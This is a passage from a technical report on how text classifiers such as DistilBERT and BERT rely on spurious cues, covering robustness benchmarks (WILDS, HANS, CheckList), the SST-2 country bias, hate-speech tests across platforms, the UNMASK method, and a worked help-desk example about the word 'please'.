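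These texts were unrelated to film reviews. A polite complaint looks like ordinary mail, and a classifier that relies on "please" may assign high confidence to a wrong label. Koh and colleagues cite research in which letting a classifier abstain when unsure worsened its results on minority groups.

### Errors in the training labels

The advantage of pre-training is smaller when some training labels are wrong. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, flipped a share of the labels in film-review data and tested ten models on correctly labelled reviews. Some of their results were:

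| Model | No labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| BERT-large | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| BERT-base | 91.4% | 80.4% |
| LSTM | 86.3% | 82.9% |
| Sum of word vectors | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| Word counts | 85.6% | 64.7% |

They conclude that pre-trained transformers are less robust to noise than some older models. Their measure divides the increase in noise by the loss of accuracy, so any model that loses almost no accuracy gets a very high score. When noise rises from 0% to 30%, the sum of word vectors scores about 130 and BERT-large scores 5, although BERT-large is still more than seven points more accurate. A company would usually prefer the more accurate model. The result for BERT-base is more worrying, since it fell below the LSTM. BERT-base is also the closest model to DistilBERT in the experiment, which did not include DistilBERT.

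Mishra and colleagues then tried to find the flipped labels automatically by looking for examples that simple classifiers using RoBERTa's vectors often got wrong. The attempt failed because the flipped labels were spread evenly over easy and hard examples. At a help desk, this kind of filter might also throw out polite complaints, which are hard for a classifier that relies on "please" because they are counterexamples to that pattern.

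### Distillation and pruning

The newspaper results don't show whether distillation makes a model less robust. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) tests this more directly. It compares BERT with several smaller models on ordinary test data and on tests designed so that a known cue no longer predicts the answer. For MultiNLI and QQP, these tests were HANS and PAWS, which Tu and colleagues had also used. The third dataset, FEVER, tests whether a model can judge if evidence supports a claim. The claim's wording often gives the answer away, so FEVER's "symmetric" test set pairs claims and evidence so that the wording alone doesn't help.

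| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER | QQP | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2% | 59.8% | 86.2% | 58.9% | 90.9% | 48.9% |
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% | 84.5% | 51.9% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| MiniLM (also distilled) | 83.1% | 51.4% | 84.2% | 53.4% | 89.9% | 46.8% |
| BERT's first six layers | 80.8% | 51.6% | 84.4% | 52.6% | 90.0% | 46.0% |
| Six layers, pre-trained from scratch | 81.6% | 52.2% | 85.8% | 54.7% | 90.0% | 46.4% |
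| BERT with 40% of its weights pruned | 84.0% | 54.7% | 86.4% | 57.2% | 90.5% | 46.6% |

DistilBERT scores 1.9 points below BERT on ordinary MultiNLI data but 8.6 points below it on HANS, where DistilBERT is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The pattern on FEVER is similar. On PAWS the two models score about the same because both do poorly.

Du and colleagues summarise these results with a ratio:

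relative bias = [(A − B)/A for the small model] / [(A − B)/A for BERT]

where A is ordinary accuracy and B is accuracy on the targeted test. A value above 1 means that the small model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT does. The averages over the three tasks were 1.159 for DistilBERT, 1.162 for MiniLM, 1.155 for BERT's first six layers and 1.130 for the six-layer model pre-trained from scratch. Du and colleagues take the higher values of the first two as a sign that distillation itself does harm. The differences are too small to carry much weight. The last two models had no teacher, and they lost nearly as much.

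Most of the loss therefore seems to be associated with having half of BERT's layers. The pruned model, made by removing the weights closest to zero during fine-tuning, supports this reading. It has about as many parameters as DistilBERT but keeps all twelve layers, and it did better than the four six-layer models on HANS and symmetric FEVER. This fits the account by Lovering and colleagues, in which a model falls back on a cue when the intended feature is hard to extract, though Du and colleagues did not measure extractability.

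Pruning also lowers accuracy, and ordinary test data can hide the loss. Removing 60% of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on MultiNLI and by 7.0 on HANS. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads barely changed accuracy on MultiNLI but lowered it to between 53.7% and 55.5% on HANS. On MultiNLI, the losses were concentrated in examples that other researchers had classed as hard because simple cues don't solve them. Accuracy on the hard examples was 16.1 points below accuracy on the easy ones with 40% of the weights removed, and 22.7 points below with 85% removed.

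Du and colleagues also tried to make compression less harmful. They fine-tuned the small model to imitate a fine-tuned BERT, but made BERT's predictions less confident on examples that were probably easy because of a cue. To find these, they measured how much the loss on each example varied across five levels of pruning, since easy examples stay easy as weights disappear. The small model then learned from

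sⱼ = pⱼᵈ / Σₖ pₖᵈ

where pⱼ is BERT's probability for label j and d is lower for easier examples. With two labels and d = 0.5, probabilities of 98% and 2% become 87.5% and 12.5%. MiniLM's accuracy on HANS rose from 51.4% to 57.8%, compared with 53.7% when it imitated BERT's unmodified predictions, and its accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly too. They did not report a trial with DistilBERT.

Since these experiments, large language models have become an alternative to small classifiers, but the trials with planted words and dates showed that a bigger model does not reliably fix the problem. A large model that works from instructions alone does not learn from a company archive that "please" goes with non-complaints, though it could bring other associations from its pre-training. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared the models' accuracy and cost, but neither measure shows which model would lose more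 accuracy in a new department.

### The WILDS benchmark

Koh and colleagues designed WILDS around shifts that matter in applications, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues chose shifts that were easy to construct from existing datasets. Every example in WILDS belongs to at least one domain, such as the hospital that took an image or the reviewer who wrote a text, and the benchmark fixes which domains go into the training and test data. Developers choose their settings on a separate validation set with its own similar shift, which keeps them from tuning a model to the test data.

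DistilBERT is the text classifier for two of the ten datasets. CivilComments-WILDS has about 450,000 comments on online articles, each judged for toxicity by at least ten crowdworkers. They also marked mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Dividing the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

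In Amazon-WILDS, a classifier predicts the star ratings of product reviews, and all the test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews. The benchmark reports the 10th percentile of the classifier's accuracy across these people, so the classifier does better for about nine in ten of them.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Accuracy where the classifier does badly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
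| CivilComments-WILDS | 92.2% | 56.0% (worst of 16 groups) | 36.2 |
| Amazon-WILDS | 71.9% | 53.8% (10th percentile of reviewers) | 18.1 |

These results come from ordinary training, and spurious cues don't explain the whole gap. In CivilComments, toxic comments are a minority, and the classifier missed many of them. For example, it correctly classified only 57.4% of those that mention other religions. A classifier that treated mentions of a religion as a sign of toxicity would make the opposite error and flag harmless comments. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training, without using identity information, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%, so the rarity of toxic comments explains a good part of the gap.

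Once the classes are balanced, some errors seem more likely to be caused by identity words. One such classifier was right on 92.6% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians but only 72.2% of those that mention Black people. Noisier labels could also explain this difference, because Koh and colleagues note that raters may disagree more about comments on some groups. They couldn't check this by training a separate classifier for each group because the groups are too small. For example, fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people.

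Dividing groups by label affects comparisons between models. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), which presents newer models for a service that scores comments for toxicity, reports a much smaller gap than DistilBERT's. But it describes its worst score as the lowest over eight subpopulations, while DistilBERT's 56.0% is the lowest over 16 groups divided by both identity and label. Suppose 10% of the comments that mention some identity are toxic, and a classifier is right on 57% of these and 96% of the rest. Its accuracy over the whole subpopulation is 0.1 × 57 + 0.9 × 96 = 92.1%, even though it misses 43% of the toxic comments.

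Chance accounts for part of the gap in Amazon-WILDS. If every reviewer had 75 test reviews and the classifier had the same 71.9% chance of being right on each, the 10th percentile of reviewer accuracy would be about 65%. The remaining 11 points or so would come from real differences between reviewers. Some people's reviews may be harder to rate; one review in the dataset complains about fading colour but gives five stars.

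WILDS is also weak evidence of how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large losses. They examined sentiment classification on Amazon reviews across product categories and years, and on Yelp reviews across users and years, but left out these shifts because accuracy did not fall appreciably. Those results agree with DistilBERT's small losses between cuisines.

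### The released sentiment model

Hugging Face distributes a DistilBERT classifier fine-tuned on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review texts labelled positive or negative. People downloaded it 3.7 million times in one month, according to *Annals of AI bias* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The classifier's model card, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, gives its accuracy as 91.3%, compared with 92.7% for BERT. The card also warns of a bias. For the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY", the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.89 if the country is France and 0.08 if it is Afghanistan.

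Aurélien Géron, a machine-learning consultant, repeated the test for other countries and plotted the results on a map. Analytics India Magazine's *Why does DistilBERT love movies filmed in India, not Iraq?* reports that India had the highest score and Iraq the lowest. Nils Reimers, a researcher at Hugging Face, replied that the fault lay mainly in the design. The sentence is neutral, but the classifier has no neutral class and must label it positive or negative. This is a fair objection to reading 0.08 as a judgement of the film, but it doesn't explain why the score depends on the country, since a two-class model could give every neutral sentence a probability near 0.5.

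Géron suspected that the associations came from pre-training and not from film reviews. He noted that Germany was one of the few Western European countries with a low score, and attributed this to the Second World War. His explanation remains a guess, because war films in the fine-tuning data might have the same effect. One could test it by replacing all country names in SST-2 with a single placeholder and fine-tuning again. If the differences persisted, pre-training would be the likely source. The source matters because the z-test of Gardner and colleagues counts words only in the labelled examples, so it could not flag a word whose association with the label came from pre-training.

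Words other than country names also have this effect. In the comments on the Language Log post, readers tried sentences about going out to eat. The classifier rated the one about Indian food positive, with a score of 0.863, and those about Polish food and barbecue negative, with scores above 0.98. The reader who tried Indian food also found that wanting to buy a car was rated negative but having bought one was rated positive. "Let's go eat babies" was rated positive with a score of 0.972, which shows that the classifier can be very confident about sentences unlike anything in a film review. All these examples are single sentences chosen for their striking results, so they can't be used to estimate a flip rate for real reviews.

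### Hate speech on four platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, combined a test on new domains with an attempt to remove spurious words. They collected posts from Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and labelled a post hateful if it attacked a protected group or its members. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each platform and tested it on all four. The scores are macro F1:

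| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Twitter | Trained on Gab | Trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 75.8 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Twitter | 59.3 | 68.8 | 61.1 | 58.2 |
| Gab | 68.2 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 64.8 |
| Stormfront | 69.6 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 78.3 |

The test posts are the same across each row, so differences in their difficulty don't affect the comparison. Training on another platform lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, far more than DistilBERT's scores fell when it was trained on another cuisine.

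To find words that might be responsible, Ramponi and Tonelli calculated each token's pointwise mutual information with the hateful class:

PMI(t, c) = log [p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c))]

The fraction divides how often the token and the class occur together by how often they would if they were unrelated. For "please" and non-complaints at the help desk, it is 0.30/(0.35 × 0.50), or about 1.7. The researchers rescaled the scores, averaged them over the four platforms and had two people sort the top 200 tokens by hand. Slurs, insults and words such as "kill" counted as legitimate evidence of hate. The spurious words included neutral names for groups, such as "women" and "muslim", and general words such as "people", "country" and "kids". The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after discussion.

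In the main trial, they replaced spurious words in the training posts with a reserved token that never occurs in the test posts. They compared this masking with deleting the words, and with training only on the third of the posts about which the model's predictions fluctuated most. Besides F1, they measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless posts that contain a neutral name for a group. These are averages over the 12 combinations of different training and test platforms:

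| Training data | Macro F1 | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Group names masked | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Group names deleted | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Other spurious words masked | 63.9 | 23.2% |
| Other spurious words deleted | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Only the third with fluctuating predictions | 62.8 | 26.0% |

Masking the group names halved the false alarms and lowered F1 by two points. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that masking works better than deletion because the information in a deleted word can pass to the words around it, while masking collects it in a token that never appears after training. Some of the improvement may simply come from the classifier flagging fewer posts of every kind, which is compatible with the lower F1.

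The drop in F1 also suggests that group names are not entirely spurious. Hate speech by definition targets a group, so a post that names one is more likely to be hate speech, just as a review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be favourable. Masking the name therefore removes a useful cue from hateful posts as well as a misleading one from harmless posts.

Masking general words such as "people" made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence that such words are harmless. The method averages over platforms, so it favours words that predict hate on all four, and a cue that holds on every platform does not reduce accuracy when the classifier is used on a different one. The words most likely to reduce accuracy are those that predict hate on only one platform. For example, "RT", the mark of a reposted tweet, was among the ten most predictive tokens on Twitter but not in the average.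 A company that wanted to know whether "please" would reduce accuracy in another department should therefore look for differences between departments rather than for the strongest words overall.

### Stable accuracy despite a strong cue

DistilBERT's accuracy did not drop measurably between cuisines, yet the released film-review classifier gives very different scores to France and Afghanistan. Both findings can hold because a test on a new domain reveals reliance on a cue only to the extent that the cue's relation to the label has changed.

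Suppose the help desk has a more capable classifier than the one-word rule, one that is right on 70% of complaints with "please" and 95% of those without it. The company uses it in two other departments, in one of which the share of polite complaints is only slightly higher than in the training data.

| Group | Accuracy | Training domain | Similar department | Very different department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
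| Complaints with "please" | 70% | 100 | 150 | 700 |
| Complaints without "please" | 95% | 900 | 850 | 300 |
| Others with "please" | 98% | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Others without "please" | 90% | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| All messages | | 93.7% | 93.0% | 86.2% |

The loss equals the share of messages that move from the second group to the first, multiplied by the 25-point difference in accuracy between them. In the similar department, 50 of 2,000 messages have moved, so the loss is 0.025 × 25, or about 0.6 points. In the very different one, the same classifier loses 0.30 × 25, or 7.5 points. Reviewers of Italian and American restaurants probably praise and criticise in much the same words, so they resemble the similar department. HANS, which was built to break the cue, is an extreme case of the very different one. The drop in politeness classification from Wikipedia to Stack Exchange presumably lies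 between the two.

A cue can also have a large effect on a neutral sentence and little effect on a clear one. The drop from 0.89 for France to 0.08 for Afghanistan is about 4.5 in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If the country name shifted every text by that amount, an enthusiastic review with a 99.5% probability of being positive would fall to 68% and still be labelled positive, while a milder review at 90% would fall to 9% and be labelled negative. Most film reviews are clearly favourable or unfavourable, and probably few name a country, so a classifier could depend this heavily on country names and still score 91.3%.

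## Tests that isolate a cue

Ordinary accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a cue, so to find the cue, someone has to suspect a word and then test whether changing it changes the prediction.

### Comparing important words across datasets

One way to find suspicious words is to look for those that influence a classifier on one collection of texts but not on another. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, did this with BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to another token's new vector. They fine-tuned BERT for sentiment and recorded how much attention the marker that represents the whole text gave to each word in the last layer. They averaged these weights over many reviews, taking the predicted label and its probability into account, and then computed

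score = log(importance) − λ / log(1 + c)

where c is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a word that occurs only twice could top the list by chance.

They computed the scores on two datasets, rescaled both lists to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. The difference is small for a word such as "excellent", which matters for restaurants and kitchenware alike, and large for "Spielberg", which matters only for films. But it is also large for "delicious", which matters only for restaurants and is good evidence there. The last step therefore replaces each word with synonyms and measures the change in accuracy, which should be small if the classifier is responding to the word's meaning.

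Crowdworkers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they considered spurious:

| Reviews | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchenware (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Each step helped, but two-thirds of the words on the final list for films were still not spurious, so a person has to check the results. The synonym test can also mislead. In one review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, but it also produced the ungrammatical "keep loaf I made fresh", which may have caused the change.

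Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a case where the spurious cue, gender, was known. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from those of other physicians, on data in which most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women. The method placed 9 of the 12 gendered words in its top 50.

The spurious words found in a classifier may cause few of its errors. Masking the words in the training data raised accuracy on other kinds of review by at most 1.4 points. It corrected only 0.24% of the kitchenware reviews that contained a spurious word and that the original classifier got wrong.

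At the help desk, this method would flag "please" if the word influenced predictions in one department but not in another. It would miss a cue that influenced predictions equally in both, because the effects would cancel out.

### Predicting which words are spurious

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, used the labels of similar sentences. For each sentence s containing a word, they searched for the most similar context without it, s*, and averaged the difference between the two labels:

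τ = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here y is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one, and N is the number of sentences with the word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive review and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", came from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. A phrase about the direction of "spielberg" matched one about the direction of "kevin", and both were positive, so the name probably doesn't matter.

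Often no close match exists, which makes τ unreliable. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to identify spurious words from τ, the quality of the matches and several other measurements, using words that people had labelled as spurious or genuine. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one, was between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets. Guessing gives 0.5. When the labelled words came from a different dataset, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74. One list of labelled words might therefore serve several departments, though the ranking would contain many mistakes.

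Removing the words ranked as most spurious raised the sentiment classifier's AUC by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews in sentences where such a word pointed to the wrong sentiment. It lowered the AUC by about 20 points in sentences where the word pointed to the right one.

This sentiment classifier used only word counts. The method can find words that are misleading in the data, but a fine-tuned transformer may not rely on the same words.

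### Can attribution find a known cue?

Attribution methods, also called salience methods, estimate how much each token contributed to a prediction. They often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes a review in which one method ranked the token "eastwood" as the most important and another ranked it as the least important. The two Google researchers and their colleagues therefore tested the methods on a cue they had planted.

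"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" added two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", to BERT's vocabulary and inserted them into some of the film reviews in SST-2. If a review contained both words, their order determined its label. One word alone had no effect on the label, so BERT had to use the pair. After training, BERT correctly labelled 100% of the test reviews that contained the pair, while a model trained on the original reviews did no better than chance on them. This established that BERT used the planted words, so a good salience method, which scores each input word by its importance to the prediction, should rank both at the top.

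| Method | How it scores a token | Share of planted words at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | Size of the output's gradient with respect to the token's vector | 100% |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to predictions on versions of the text with words masked | 78% |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank input and the text | 71% |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the token's vector | 31% |

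The simplest method did best. Single planted words were easy to find, and the methods differed mainly on pairs. Filippova and Ebert warn that a method that works for one model may not work for another, so a DistilBERT user would have to repeat the check.

These results weaken the evidence about politeness from Hayati, Kang and Ungar, who used integrated gradients and found that BERT gave little weight to words such as "thank". If the method can miss nonsense words that fully determine the label, it may also miss the influence of "thank", especially when that influence depends on other words in the request. A low attribution score is therefore a poor reason to rule out a word as a cue.

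### HANS, CheckList, contrast sets and HateCheck

Researchers have also written test collections by hand for cues they already suspected. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It tests three rules that a model might use to decide that one sentence follows from another:

- **Lexical overlap:** the second sentence uses only words from the first, as in the earlier example of the lawyer and the judge.
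- **Subsequence:** the second sentence is an unbroken part of the first. "The manager near the clients laughed" contains "the clients laughed" but doesn't imply it.
- **Constituent:** the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. "If the clients paid, the manager laughed" doesn't imply "the clients paid".

In half of the pairs the second sentence does follow, so a model that always applied these rules would score 50%. Overall accuracy therefore hides a great deal, as recent results from Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, illustrate. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI in the ordinary way:

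| HANS pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Second sentence follows | over 97% | over 97% |
| Doesn't follow, lexical overlap | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Doesn't follow, subsequence | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Doesn't follow, constituent | 5.3% | 40.7% |
| All pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |

HANS is still used in 2026, and these base-size models still fail much of it. But its scores are hard to compare between papers because they depend on details such as training length, and a model can score high by learning the templates.

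*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method for writing tests for any task. A minimum functionality test checks simple cases with an obvious label. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, and a directional test makes a change that should move the prediction in a particular direction. For a help desk, inserting "please" is an invariance test, while adding "this is the third broken kettle you have sent me" is a directional test, because it should not make a message look less like a complaint. Ribeiro and colleagues found failures in commercial sentiment services as well as in BERT and RoBERTa, including predictions that changed with the name of a place. Géron's map of film-review scores by country is essentially the same test. In Ribeiro and colleagues' user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as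 many bugs as those without it.

Contrast sets instead use small edits that usually change the correct label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Artzi and colleagues had experts edit test examples from ten datasets in this way. Accuracy was lower on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25 points. A help desk could pair "Please replace the kettle, which arrived broken" with "Please send a second kettle, as the first is excellent". Both contain "please", so the one-word classifier gets only one of them right. A classifier that labels everything a complaint also gets only one right, but it would pass any test that merely inserts "please" into complaints, so it is best to use both kinds of test.

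Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues built *HateCheck* (2021) to test hate-speech classifiers. Of its 29 tests, 18 use hateful posts and 11 use harmless posts that resemble them, such as posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Fine-tuned BERT models misclassified most of the posts that quoted hate speech this way, which suggests the models reacted to hateful phrases and missed how the writer was using them. A version for ten more languages followed in 2022.

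CheckList and contrast sets now serve more as models for new tests than as fixed benchmarks. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes both as related to a new library of 68 text edits, while Ravuru and Srivastava consider template methods such as CheckList effective for targeted tests but brittle. All four collections have been public for years, so the pre-training data of recent language models may include them. This makes comparisons between DistilBERT and newer models less reliable, although DistilBERT itself is unaffected because its pre-training data is older.

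### UNMASK

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published UNMASK, a program that finds candidate cues and tests them without human labels beyond those in the training data. It first gives GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels. GPT-4o proposes patterns that should be irrelevant to the task and writes each as a rule, a line of code that is true or false for any text. A rule for the help desk might be true whenever a message contains "please". GPT-4o produced 625 rules from 5,000 MultiNLI pairs, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed.

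The next step uses the labels to measure each rule's odds ratio, which compares the odds of a label with and without the cue. At the help desk, the odds that a message is not a complaint are 600 to 100 with "please" and 400 to 900 without it, so the odds ratio is

(600/100) / (400/900) = 13.5

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. UNMASK splits the examples into 70% and 30%, and keeps a rule if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant in both parts, after correction for the number of tests. It then ranks the rules by odds ratio, frequency and how well they predict the label, and selects ten.

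The final step edits the texts to test whether a model uses the cue. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the cue and keep the correct label. The program checks that the rule is now false, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without knowing the intended answer. For each accepted edit, UNMASK computes

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where "label" is the one that usually goes with the cue. A cue counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level. These are the results for MultiNLI, with the changes in probability for BERT:

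| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Follows | 3.2 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Follows | 3.1 | −11.4 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradicts | 5.6 | −8.6 | Both |
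| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "All", "never" or similar in both, negative in only one | Contradicts | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | No model |

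UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa. For under $10 in language model fees, it rediscovered word overlap and negation, which researchers had taken years to document.

The cue with the highest odds ratio was the only one that failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association. The principle is right, but this cue is weak evidence for it, because it failed only for lack of data: the test had 27 pairs. The average fall was 7.4 points, more than for two of the confirmed cues, and they estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

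Three of the nine confirmed cues are versions of word overlap, and five of the other six involve negation or absolute words, so they aren't nine separate findings. The edits usually removed all the cues in a text at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each contributes. One edit removed four cues. It replaced "no one knows this construction style" with "this construction style is unknown" and introduced "cannot", but the program recorded the negation as removed because its rule for negation doesn't include "cannot".

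A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. Most of the failures were subtle, such as weakening "never" to "rarely".

### Legitimate words in UNMASK

On the sentiment datasets SST-2 and IMDb, UNMASK selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible". It had enough examples to test 13 of the 20 rules on BERT and confirmed none, with an average change of less than one percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because such words express the sentiment itself, and they conclude that the test separates legitimate words from spurious cues.

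An edit had to keep the review's sentiment, so if it removed "terrible", other words had to convey the criticism. The small changes therefore show that BERT could judge the sentiment without words like "terrible", but not that it ignored them when they were present. The trial also used only one training run of one model.

On CivilComments, by contrast, UNMASK confirmed all ten cues on both models, with falls of 24 to 67 points for BERT. Six cues contained identity terms, such as words for religions and ethnic groups, which researchers had long suspected as cues. But the largest fall came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are legitimate evidence that a comment is toxic. UNMASK can establish that a model depends on a word, but a person has to judge whether that dependence is appropriate.

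Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of the process on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers that developers use to evaluate reward models, which score such answers. They report an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in its safety section, but in their full list this figure belongs to a narrower pattern, a request for personal information answered with a refusal phrase. Apologetic words such as "sorry" have an odds ratio of 25.5. They tested no reward model here, so it is unknown whether any model rewards the apology. The preference may also be correct, since refusing to reveal personal information is often right.

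### Retraining with the discovered cues

A further test of the rules is whether they help to improve a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to divide the CivilComments training data into groups by cue and label, then retrained only BERT's classification head on equal numbers from each group. For comparison, they repeated the retraining with cues from simpler sources. These are averages over three training runs:

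| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words most associated with toxicity | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Associated words that passed the statistical checks | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o's suggestions, unchecked | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic rules were an adequate substitute. The ten most associated words were all insults, which may be why they helped less than rules that included identities.

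Most of the benefit seems to come from finding and statistically checking the cues. The 71.8% figure uses only the nine cues that also passed a stricter test, in which the edit removed one cue and left the others in place. With all ten cues, worst-group accuracy was 70.7%, and individual runs varied by more than this difference. The ranking also depended on the retraining method. Training the classifier alongside a small model of the cues gave 69.3% with the ten associated words and only 66.0% with UNMASK.

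On MultiNLI, the best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its ordinary accuracy by about a point. BERT still scored far below RoBERTa, which reached 74.5% on HANS without retraining. The experiments did not include DistilBERT.

### An insertion test for "please"

A company that already suspects "please" is a spurious cue can skip the search for candidate words. In this invented test, it takes 200 complaints that contain no politeness markers and that its DistilBERT classifier labels correctly. After it inserts "please" into each message, the classifier labels 16 of them "other". The flip rate is 16/200, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%.

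Some of these messages might have been so close to the boundary between the labels that any extra word would have flipped them. To test this, the company makes another version of each complaint with "also" in place of "please", and 5 of them (2.5%) flip. The effect specific to "please" is therefore about 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 percentage points.

Both versions come from the same 200 complaints, so the company should compare them complaint by complaint. Suppose 3 complaints flip in both versions. Then 13 flip only with "please" and 2 only with "also". If the words were equally disruptive, each of these 15 complaints would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.7% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 9 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

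The inserted word has to sound natural. A customer would not write "Please my parcel never arrived", so a flipped prediction might only reflect the odd wording. The test should use complaints that contain a request, such as "Could you send a replacement?", where both "please" and "also" fit. Its result then applies only to such complaints.

The effect of "please" may also differ between questions and commands. If half of the 200 complaints contained questions and half contained commands, 15 of the 16 flips might occur in the complaints with questions. The flip rates would then be 15% for questions and 1% for commands, so the overall rate of 8% would not describe either group. The company should report the two rates separately and test enough complaints of each kind to estimate both.

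Counting label flips also misses smaller effects. A message whose predicted probability of being a complaint falls from 98% to 60% keeps its label, so it helps to record the average change in probability, as UNMASK does. The reverse edit, deleting "please" from messages that are not complaints, is also useful because the classifier may treat the word's absence as a sign of a complaint.

Comparing accuracy before and after the edits can hide their effect if the edits correct some errors and cause others. When Tran swapped easily confused words in a test of large language models on science questions, each model's accuracy was almost unchanged, but around fifty of its answers changed. The company's test avoids this problem because it starts with only messages that were classified correctly.

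The flip rate can also give a rough forecast of additional misses. In the help desk's new department, 700 of 1,000 complaints contain "please", compared with 100 per 1,000 in the training data. If the word alone makes the classifier miss 5.5% of the additional 600, it will miss about 33 more complaints, or between 11 and 55 given the interval. This assumes that the new department's complaints resemble the 200 in every other way, which is unlikely.

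### Calibration and cues

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should be right on about 90% of the messages to which it gives a probability of 90%. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. A low error sounds like a sign of a trustworthy classifier, but it says nothing about how the classifier reaches its decisions.

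The one-word rule at the help desk makes this clear. Suppose that it gives "other" a probability of 85.7% if a message contains "please" and gives "complaint" 69.2% if it doesn't. These are exactly the shares of correct predictions in the training domain, so the calibration error is zero, even though the classifier uses nothing but "please". In the new department, it is right on only 46.2% of messages with the word and 42.9% of those without it. The error becomes

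0.65 × |46.2 − 85.7| + 0.35 × |42.9 − 69.2| ≈ 35 points

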